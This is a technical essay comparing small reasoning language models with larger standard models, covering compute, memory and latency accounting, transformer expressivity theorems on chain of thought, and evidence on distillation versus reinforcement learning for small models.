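In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on chat tasks, one with thinking before each response and one without. The thinking copy outperformed both the other copy and Meta's standard 70B model. Telling the 70B model to plan its response first made it worse, so a prompt could not replace the training. The two 8B models are the same size, but the comparison does not equalise compute.

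### Counting the compute of an answer

Generating an answer is usually estimated to take two FLOPs per active parameter per token. By that estimate, a 14B reasoning model that writes 8,793 tokens uses about 4.7 times as much compute as a standard mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters that writes 711. These lengths are illustrative and come from R1's and GPT-4o's averages on DeepSeek's competition problems.

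- Reasoning model: 2 × 14 billion × 8,793 = 246 trillion FLOPs
- Standard model: 2 × 37 billion × 711 = 53 trillion FLOPs

The smaller model uses about 4.7 times as much compute as the larger one, even though it uses less than half as much per token. To match the larger model's compute, it would have to finish in about 1,900 tokens.

This estimate omits most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) derive a fuller formula in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They estimate that attention takes about 12% of the compute when the text is 4,000 tokens long and over half at 32,000. For a 14B model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, the formula adds about 13% to the compute for an 8,793-token answer, which would raise the ratio in the example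 from 4.7 to a little over 5.

The small model does not always use more compute. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports accuracy and answer length for several Qwen3 models on a set of hard reasoning problems. The last column below shows the compute estimated from those lengths using the two-FLOPs rule.

| Model | Mode | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Trillion FLOPs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | 29.2 | 26,143 | 89 |
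| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 47.7 | 27,716 | 443 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Non-thinking | 6.9 | 3,886 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Non-thinking | 14.0 | 4,447 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Non-thinking | 14.9 | 2,846 | 182 |
| Qwen3-235B | Non-thinking | 18.9 | 3,002 | 132 |

By this rule, the 1.7B model in thinking mode outscores Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode while using a third less compute. Its answers are so long that counting attention nearly doubles its compute, to about 167 trillion FLOPs. This is somewhat more than Qwen3-235B uses and somewhat less than Qwen3-32B uses, so the small model still outscores both at roughly equal compute.

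These problems favour the small model, because the benchmark's designers wanted to catch models that think too little. Without thinking, increasing the size from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters adds only 12 points, so using compute for a larger model gains little. The larger model wins on the benchmark's easy questions, where the 8B model scores 95.9% without thinking and the 1.7B model scores 93.8% after an average of 1,521 thinking tokens. Whether a small reasoning model wins at equal compute depends on how much increasing a standard model's size would improve its score on the same task.

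### Compute-accuracy frontiers of published models

Prucs and colleagues looked for the same kind of frontier among 19 models with public weights. They gave each model one attempt at every question and limited its answers only by the maximum text length it can handle. The table shows four of the models. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

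| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | 76.7 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 4B | 50.0 | 33.3 | 52.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 3B | 53.3 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 26.7 | 13.3 | 49.0 | 88.2 | 91.4 |

The 4B thinking model scores 23 points higher than the 30B instruct model on AIME, the same on GPQA Diamond and slightly lower on the two easier tests. It has far fewer parameters to store but doesn't use less compute per token, since the 30B model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The thinking model therefore uses more compute per answer unless it generates fewer tokens.

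Prucs and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models dominate the frontier for this reason, especially on harder tests. They also conclude that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters can match models of 30 billion or more with less compute by reasoning for longer. This holds only among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The largest dense model they list is Gemma 3 27B, an older standard model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of newer training.

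Stored parameters matter even when a model uses little compute per token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura et al. (2026) found that memorisation improves as total parameters increase, while reasoning is best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. Neither GRPO nor more compute at test time changed either pattern.

Extra reasoning also stops improving scores sooner on some tests than on others. At low, medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 43.3%, 56.6% and 80.0% on AIME 2025. On GPQA Diamond it scored 55.0%, 68.6% and 70.7%, with most of the gain coming from the first increase in effort. On GSM8K all three scores were between 92% and 94%. Almost every model used more compute on its wrong answers than on its right ones, probably in part because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

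The models' exact positions on this frontier are uncertain because each model attempted each problem only once. Some results also differ widely from the developers' own. For example, DeepSeek's 8B Qwen3 student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, whereas DeepSeek reported 76.3%.

### Memory and waiting time

Someone running a model on a laptop or a single graphics card may run out of memory before compute becomes a problem. Memory has to hold the model's weights (its parameters) and a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. When a small model reasons at length, the cache can take more memory than the weights. In Qwen3-4B with each weight stored in 4 bits, for example, the weights take 2.49 GB and the cache for a 32,000-token answer takes 4.42 GB.

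In *Not All Bits Are Equal* (ICLR 2026), Kim, Ewer and colleagues tested how best to allocate a fixed amount of memory by varying the size, precision and answer length of Qwen3 models in more than 1,700 combinations. If a model was about to stop before the chosen length, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. Once it reached that length, they made it answer.

They found a threshold at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of a 4B model stored at 8 bits per weight. Below this threshold, using extra memory for a larger model or more precise weights raised AIME 2025 scores more than using it for longer reasoning. Two of their comparisons show this at almost equal memory. The cache sizes given below for 6,000 and 10,000 tokens are scaled from their 18,000-token figures.

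| Model | Tokens | Weights, GB | Cache, GB | Total, GB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 8-bit | 18,000 | 0.71 | 1.92 | 2.63 | Lower |
| 1.7B, 8-bit | 6,000 | 1.93 | 0.64 | 2.57 | Higher |
| 1.7B, 8-bit | 18,000 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 3.85 | Lower |
| 4B, 4-bit | 10,000 | 2.49 | 1.37 | 3.86 | Higher |

Above the threshold, longer reasoning was the better use of memory until accuracy stopped improving. With more than 10 GB available, the best combinations all allowed over 20,000 tokens. Majority voting was worthwhile only above the threshold, because each parallel attempt needs its own cache.

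The best precision depended on the task. In mathematics, an 8B model at 8 bits beat a 14B model at 4 bits when both used about 9 GB. On GPQA Diamond, 4-bit weights were generally better because they leave room for more parameters. All these models had reasoning training, so the results concern how long a small model should reason and do not compare it with a larger standard model. The threshold also assumes one user. When many requests share one copy of the weights, the weights use less memory per request.

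Long reasoning also takes time. Kim and colleagues found that a 14B model running on an Nvidia A100 processor took 137.7 seconds to write 6,000 tokens at 16 bits per weight, and 130.1 seconds to write 10,000 tokens at 4 bits. At those speeds, the 8,793-token answer in the earlier example would take about two to three and a half minutes.

Waiting time does not always follow FLOPs, however. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, explain that when a processor generates one answer, it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. It can use the same reading to advance many answers at once. Their simple model puts the time for one step at the larger of

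bP / β and 2BP / F

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per weight, β the memory bandwidth, B the number of answers in progress and F the FLOPs per second. On Nvidia's B200, the second term overtakes the first at about 290 simultaneous answers with 16-bit weights. Below that, extra parallel answers add little time.

They then compared eight attempts by a 7B Qwen programming model with one attempt by the 32B version. Neither is a reasoning model. A program ran each of the small model's solutions on visible tests and chose one, which was scored on hidden tests.

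| Test | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed advantage of 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8 | 77.9 | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4 | 85.1 | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 27.1 | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7 | 56.6 | 1.3 times |

If all attempts were equally long, the small model would use 1.75 times as many FLOPs, yet it finished sooner on every benchmark because its attempts ran in parallel. A single chain of thought cannot be sped up this way, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and colleagues also got better accuracy for a given waiting time by running parallel attempts that skipped the reasoning block. Both methods need a way to choose the right attempt. The 32B model would presumably also improve with eight attempts and the same tests.

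### When one model reasons and another answers

In all these experiments, the model that writes the reasoning also gives the answer. Khalafyan (2025), in *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, separated the two steps. Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote chains of thought for 448 GPQA questions. Models of all five sizes then received each chain and had to reply with only the letter of an answer.

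| Model that reasons | Model that answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 14B | 59.15% |
| 14B | 0.6B | 54.24% |
| 0.6B | 14B | 20.54% |

The 0.6B model scored only five points below the 14B model when both used the 14B model's reasoning. But when the 14B model used the 0.6B model's reasoning, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Size mattered mainly for writing the reasoning, and Khalafyan found that accuracy rose steadily with the size of the model that wrote it. The 0.6B model's reasoning averaged 14,566 tokens, compared with 4,639 for the 14B model's, but the extra length did not make up for the model's smaller size.

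Khalafyan suggests saving money by using a strong model to generate the reasoning and a small one to write the answer. This would save very little on a single question, because generating the reasoning takes nearly all the compute. It could be worthwhile if many requests reused the same stored reasoning.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested whether a stronger model can recover from bad reasoning. They took partial reasoning chains that had led one model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond and gave them to another, usually larger model. When the second model was given the first 80% of a chain and had to answer at once, it was right 16% to 25% of the time and repeated the first model's mistake 50% to 66% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 26% to 50% of the time, and 43% to 68% of the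 time if it was given only the first 20% of the chain. The 14B model's very low score in Khalafyan's experiment is therefore partly due to having to answer immediately.

Formatting may also contribute. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chains contained a box for the final answer, which pushed the model towards option A and lowered its accuracy.

They also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters or just its length and style. Across GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, a model's full chain of reasoning raised its accuracy by 18 to 33 points over answering with no reasoning. Random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and reasoning from a different question changed it by −18 to +3. The original tokens in shuffled order raised accuracy by up to 11 points, so even isolated words and numbers carry some useful information,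 but most of the benefit came from coherent reasoning about the question.

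## Why longer reasoning can replace parameters on some tasks and not on others

Small reasoning models outperform larger standard models most on logic puzzles and competition mathematics, but trail them on factual recall. A theoretical explanation is that long reasoning gives a model more computing steps but cannot supply information missing from both the question and the model's parameters.

### Steps per token

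Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, using the results of the layer below. A calculation can therefore have only as many successive steps as the model has layers, however long the question is. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, call the number of layers the depth. Width is roughly how much information the model can process for each token within a layer.

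Larger models gain much more width than depth. Qwen3-235B has 59 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but only 2.6 times as many layers (94 compared with 36).

A model can also add depth by writing tokens. Each token joins the input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, the 36-layer model can perform up to 360,000 successive layer computations, compared with 94 for the 94-layer model if it answers with a single token.

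### A worked example

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and someone rearranges them by following a list of instructions. "Swap" exchanges the first two books, and "rotate" moves the first book to the end.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| Swap | BACDE |
| Rotate | ACDEB |
| Swap | CADEB |
| Rotate | ADEBC |

Someone working through the list only has to remember the current order and their place in it. Five books have 120 possible orders, so the order takes about seven bits of memory whether the list has four instructions or 4,000. A model can write the new order after each instruction, and each line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. A small model can do this as well as a large one if it makes no mistakes.

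Answering at once is harder because the order of the instructions matters. Rotating and then swapping gives CBDEA, while swapping and then rotating gives ACDEB. If every instruction were "rotate", the model could count them, which it can do in parallel. For a mixed list, the natural parallel method is to combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions and one more each time the list doubles, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide.

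Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a task like this one. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement did well even with few layers. As a control, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let them feed those predictions back into their input. These models did not solve the task, so the benefit came from reusing written results, not just from the extra training targets.

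### What transformers can compute with and without a chain

Theorists compare one pass through a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. They group problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

- **AC⁰:** circuits of constant depth with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. They cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.
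- **TC⁰:** the same, with added gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count.
- **NC¹:** circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. They can solve the bookshelf problem by combining pairs.
- **L:** programs whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of n.
- **P:** programs that finish in polynomial time.
- **P/poly:** circuits of polynomial size, with a different circuit allowed for each input length.

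*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes models whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The table compares its results with those of Li and colleagues for models with fixed precision.

| Tokens written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal, growing precision | Li and colleagues, fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
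| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log n | Within L | Still within AC⁰ |
| About n | Can track any process with a fixed number of states | The same |
| Polynomially many | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

The bookshelf has 120 possible states, so a reasoning chain about as long as the list is enough. A chain of about log n tokens adds little because there are only polynomially many such chains, and a shallow circuit can try them all at once.

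In both proofs of the bottom row, the transformer carries out a longer computation one token at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and attention retrieves what the machine stored earlier. In Li and colleagues' proof, each token gives the output of one gate in a circuit.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

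Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they were the same, a circuit of constant depth could solve the bookshelf problem for lists of any length, and a wide enough transformer might do so without a chain. Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that such a task needs a chain therefore assumes that the classes differ. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) uses the same assumption to show that a transformer of fixed depth cannot evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions in one pass, even if its width grows polynomially with their length.

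This question apparently remains open, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026. OpenAI proved that L = RL, which means that random choices don't help programs with very little memory (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026), but the proof does not separate L from P. Proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP concern circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

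The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result. The transformer theorems do not use that hypothesis, but its refutation shows that a widely used assumption can be false.

Some conclusions don't depend on unproved assumptions. A fixed-precision transformer without a chain of thought can compute only functions in AC⁰, so it cannot determine whether a long bit string has an odd or even number of 1s, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. The task becomes easy with a chain of about n tokens, where n is the length of the string.

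Merrill and Sabharwal's bound on running time also implies that some problems require a chain of reasoning if the transformer's size is fixed. One pass of such a transformer over n input tokens takes roughly n² steps to simulate, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems solvable in n³ steps cannot be solved in about n². The transformer therefore cannot solve these problems in one pass, but it can with a chain of n³ tokens. However, this argument depends on the total amount of computation, so it leaves open whether a model that grew wider with the input could solve them in one pass.

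Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a slightly longer chain of thought makes more problems solvable. For inputs of length n, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 written tokens but not with about n. Earlier results already implied such a gap between n and n⁹. By padding inputs with blank symbols, the authors show that if the first small increase in length added nothing, the next would add nothing either. Repeating this argument up to n⁹ would contradict the known gap. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not that any familiar problem is one of them.

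Long reasoning has limits even on problems that contain all the necessary information. If P ≠ NP, no reasoning chain of polynomial length can solve every case of problems such as colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026).

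### How much fits into one pass

The theorems show that a model of fixed depth eventually fails, but not how soon. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon, using small transformers trained from scratch. Its hardest task resembles the bookshelf problem but uses only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.

With a chain, the models were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained without a chain could follow about eight rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight, so each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number they could follow. Depth may help even more on other tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites work in which small transformers learned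 to find paths through networks, and the area they could search grew exponentially with depth.

A larger model's extra layers help more than you would expect from their number. But it still needs more layers to handle a longer list in one pass, while a small model can handle the longer list by writing more lines.

### Why facts behave differently

Longer reasoning cannot reliably produce an obscure person's birthday unless the model has stored the date or can derive it from other information it has. The model generates its chain of thought using only the prompt, its parameters and random sampling, so the chain cannot contain information about the birthday that the prompt and parameters lack. In principle, a small transformer could run a much larger model step by step, but only if its prompt contained the larger model's parameters.

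Long reasoning can still help a model retrieve a fact it has stored. That may be why R1-Zero recalled more facts than its base model. Reasoning can also help a model rule out wrong options or infer a new fact from stored ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies to measure how much knowledge they could store. The models stored about two bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when they saw it 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model could hold at most 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, and a 70-billion-parameter model 17.5 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models kept most of this capacity, so recall should depend more on total parameters than on active ones.

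Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict a string only by memorising it. The two results are compatible because this figure estimates total storage for particular training examples, while Allen-Zhu and Li's measures knowledge of facts that a model can use in its answers. Both figures come from controlled experiments on models much smaller than today's largest, and a model trained on ordinary text also needs parameters for language and skills.

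By either measure, storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Writing more tokens at test time does not increase it.

### The predicted split

A small reasoning model should therefore do best on problems that contain the information needed to solve them and require many steps that build on one another, each simple enough for the model to do. Logic grids fit this description closely, and competition mathematics fits it fairly well. Questions about isolated facts meet none of these conditions, so the larger model should do better on them.

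Graduate science questions should fall in between because they need both facts and reasoning. In an invented example, a question requires two facts. A small reasoning model recalls each fact with probability 0.8 and reasons correctly with probability 0.9, so it answers correctly about 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). A larger standard model recalls each fact with probability 0.95 but reasons correctly with probability 0.6, so it answers correctly about 54% of the time. If training raises the larger model's probability of reasoning correctly to 0.9, its score rises to about 81%. Two models can therefore have similar science scores for different reasons, and a large reasoning model should beat both.

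Published scores on ZebraLogic, AIME, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA follow this order. They support the theory only modestly, because the pattern was already visible and reasoning training also concentrates on mathematics and puzzles. The Qwen3 results with thinking off are a better test. The largest model barely beat the 4-billion-parameter one on ZebraLogic but was well ahead on GPQA Diamond, as the theory predicts.

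### From the theorems to real models

The theorems apply to transformers of every size. They show that a model with a long chain can solve problems that no model can solve without one. A larger model that wrote an equally long and useful chain would have at least the same advantage. Standard models also write out some reasoning steps. GPT-4o's short answers to competition problems already gave it hundreds of forward passes, and the theory does not show that those problems need thousands.

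The theorems also do not show that training will find the solutions they prove possible, and Merrill and Sabharwal make no claim about learning. He et al. tested an easier rearrangement task that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. Their models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy on long lists, because training did not find that solution. In another test, they trained models to write only every second intermediate result, or fewer, and accuracy stayed at chance. This was probably also a failure of training, since a four-layer model can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

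Large models show the same gap between what is possible and what they have learned. He and colleagues described the 60-arrangement task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, none scored above 3%, even with only four rearrangements. Four is far too few for depth to be the obstacle, and the models did equally badly on tasks that don't need many sequential steps. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on four rearrangements but only 29% on eight. A chain makes long calculations possible, but the model must still do each step correctly.

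It is also unclear how much real benchmarks depend on long sequences of steps. He et al. replaced the finished reasoning of several models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. These models depended on their reasoning, but they had not been trained to work without it, and nobody knows how well the best possible single-pass model would do. The theorems cannot settle this because they concern inputs that grow without limit, while benchmark problems are short.

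## Whether small models gain more from their own reinforcement learning or from a larger teacher

Long reasoning helps a small model only if training produces chains of thought that lead to correct answers. The model can discover them through reinforcement learning on its own attempts or learn them from a stronger model. If small models can discover them alone, their high scores are evidence that this kind of problem does not need a large model, but if they have to copy them, those scores depend partly on a large model.

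### DeepSeek's test at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek-AI tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one version, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained the other, R1's 32-billion-parameter student, only by distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba.

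| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | R1 student, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5 | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled student outscored Qwen2.5-32B-Zero on every test. Its lead was about four standard errors on LiveCodeBench and two on AIME, but less than one and a half on GPQA Diamond, a science test, so that gap could be due to chance. A single answer from the student was also right more often than a vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, so inconsistency between attempts does not fully explain the weaker model's lower scores.

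Reinforcement learning probably also took more compute. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 512 answers at each step. If it did the same for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, that model generated over five million answers during training, while the student was trained on only 800,000 samples.

DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model repeatedly failed to improve AIME scores. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and made no good use of the extra text. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and concluded that how well reinforcement learning from a base model works depends heavily on the model's capacity.

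In a later run, however, a small model gained a lot from its own reinforcement learning. Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, which beat GPT-4o on AIME 2024 (22.3% to 9.3%), had about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning and no teacher. On AIME 2025 it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the instruct version of the same model. Memorised problems cannot explain that gain, which is three times the largest change that spurious rewards produced on the same exam in experiments by Shao and colleagues.

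Size alone therefore does not explain the failed runs. Qwen2-Math-7B is specialized for mathematics, so it probably solved enough training problems at the start to give reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce.

### Distillation on the teacher's text

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from solutions that the teacher has already written.

1. The teacher writes a solution to each problem, including its chain of thought. Developers may discard solutions with wrong answers.
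2. The student reads the problem and the beginning of the teacher's solution, then assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The loss for that position is small if the student gave a high probability to the token the teacher wrote, and large otherwise.
4. The update adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss over all positions.

For a problem x and a teacher solution made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

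L = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the student's probability. A token that the student considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it considered 1% likely adds 4.6.

A small model trained on a larger teacher's solutions can learn from any problem the teacher can solve, even one the small model would never solve itself. But a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

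The weakness of this method is that the student practises only on the teacher's text. When it writes its own, it may make a mistake the teacher would not, and then has to continue from text unlike any it trained on. A student without the capacity to reproduce everything its teacher does may also produce implausible steps that fall between the teacher's different approaches, as *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) explains.

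### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher only evaluate.

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads that solution and computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. The update lowers the probability of tokens that the student favoured more than the teacher did, and raises the probability of those it favoured less.

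The loss for one solution is

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where v runs over the possible next tokens, p_T is the teacher's probability, and both probabilities depend on the problem and on what the student has written so far. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so computing the full sum at every position is expensive. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely.

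On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives that reward as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. If the student gives a token 30% and the teacher gives it 3%, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.69. A 10,000-token answer therefore receives 10,000 rewards, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer. The student receives these rewards even when all its attempts are wrong. It can also have several specialist teachers, with each problem sent to the teacher for its subject.

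The two methods also differ in what they train a limited student to do. On average, ordinary distillation minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. For example, a teacher might solve a type of problem by algebra 49% of the time and by geometry 49% of the time, and get it wrong the remaining 2%. A small student might learn both methods badly or one method well.

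| Student | Algebra | Geometry | Goes wrong | Divergence in ordinary distillation | Divergence in on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, badly | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| One method, well | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Ordinary distillation favours the student that goes wrong 40% of the time, because it heavily penalises neglecting anything the teacher often does. On-policy distillation favours the reliable student, even though that student almost never does geometry. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the first tendency "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking".

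### Alibaba's comparison on Qwen3-8B

Alibaba used both methods for its smaller Qwen3 models. Each student first learned from text that larger models had written in thinking and non-thinking modes. It then wrote its own answers, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B as the teacher. To see what the second stage contributed, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first stage and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and code problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the results below, with pass@64 in brackets. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

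| Test | First stage only | Then reinforcement learning | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Its advantage was ten points on AIME 2025 but two on GPQA Diamond, which is well within the noise. The pass@64 difference is one problem out of 30 on each AIME exam.

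*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning need nearly equal computation per update when the teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Distillation runs the student and the teacher over each answer, while reinforcement learning runs the student and a reference copy of the student. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the usual estimates give about 128 billion FLOPs per token for on-policy distillation and 80 billion for reinforcement learning. At those rates, and with equally efficient use of the processors, the saving must have come from on-policy distillation needing about 16 times fewer tokens, which is plausible for a method that corrects every token.

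The 1,800 hours cover only the distilled student's training. The teacher had already undergone its own reinforcement learning, and the student trained by reinforcement learning had no comparable help at this stage. For a developer that already has a strong large model, distillation is clearly the better choice here. The result does not show how a developer without one could create the ability.

### Better recipes for reinforcement learning

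DeepSeek's result for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero might reflect a poor training recipe. *DAPO* started from the same base model and reached 50% on AIME 2024 with half as many training steps. But that score is only three points higher than DeepSeek's, or about one problem in 30, and R1's student still scores 23 points higher than *DAPO*'s model.

SimpleRL-Zoo, an open recipe for applying GRPO directly to base models, has also worked on small models. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with it on GSM8K and two sets of competition-style problems, MATH-500 and Minerva Math. Average accuracy rose from 24% to 40% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 70% to 82% for one with 7 billion. These gains are compatible with DeepSeek's failed runs, because all three tests are much easier than AIME. Roy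 and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning improved the smallest Qwen model on MATH-500 but hardly at all on AIME.

Reinforcement learning can also follow distillation. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared R1's 7-billion-parameter student with AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B, which other teams made by applying reinforcement learning to that student. They also included their own OpenThinker3-7B, which they trained by ordinary distillation alone.

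| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 800,000 samples from R1 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| AceReason-7B | The same, then reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| Skywork-7B | The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.3 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million samples from QwQ-32B | 69.0 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 53.7 |

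Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score of the student model distilled from R1 by 9 to 13 points, so that model had not reached the limit of what its size allows. But OpenThinker3 reached about the same level with better teacher data alone.

The improvement on GPQA Diamond is probably smaller than the table shows. DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the R1 student that scores 33.2% here, and using that figure would reduce OpenThinker3's lead in science to less than five points. Guha and colleagues also measured only 24.6% for the standard model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is below random guessing, while Alibaba reports 36.4%.

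### Why the experiments disagree

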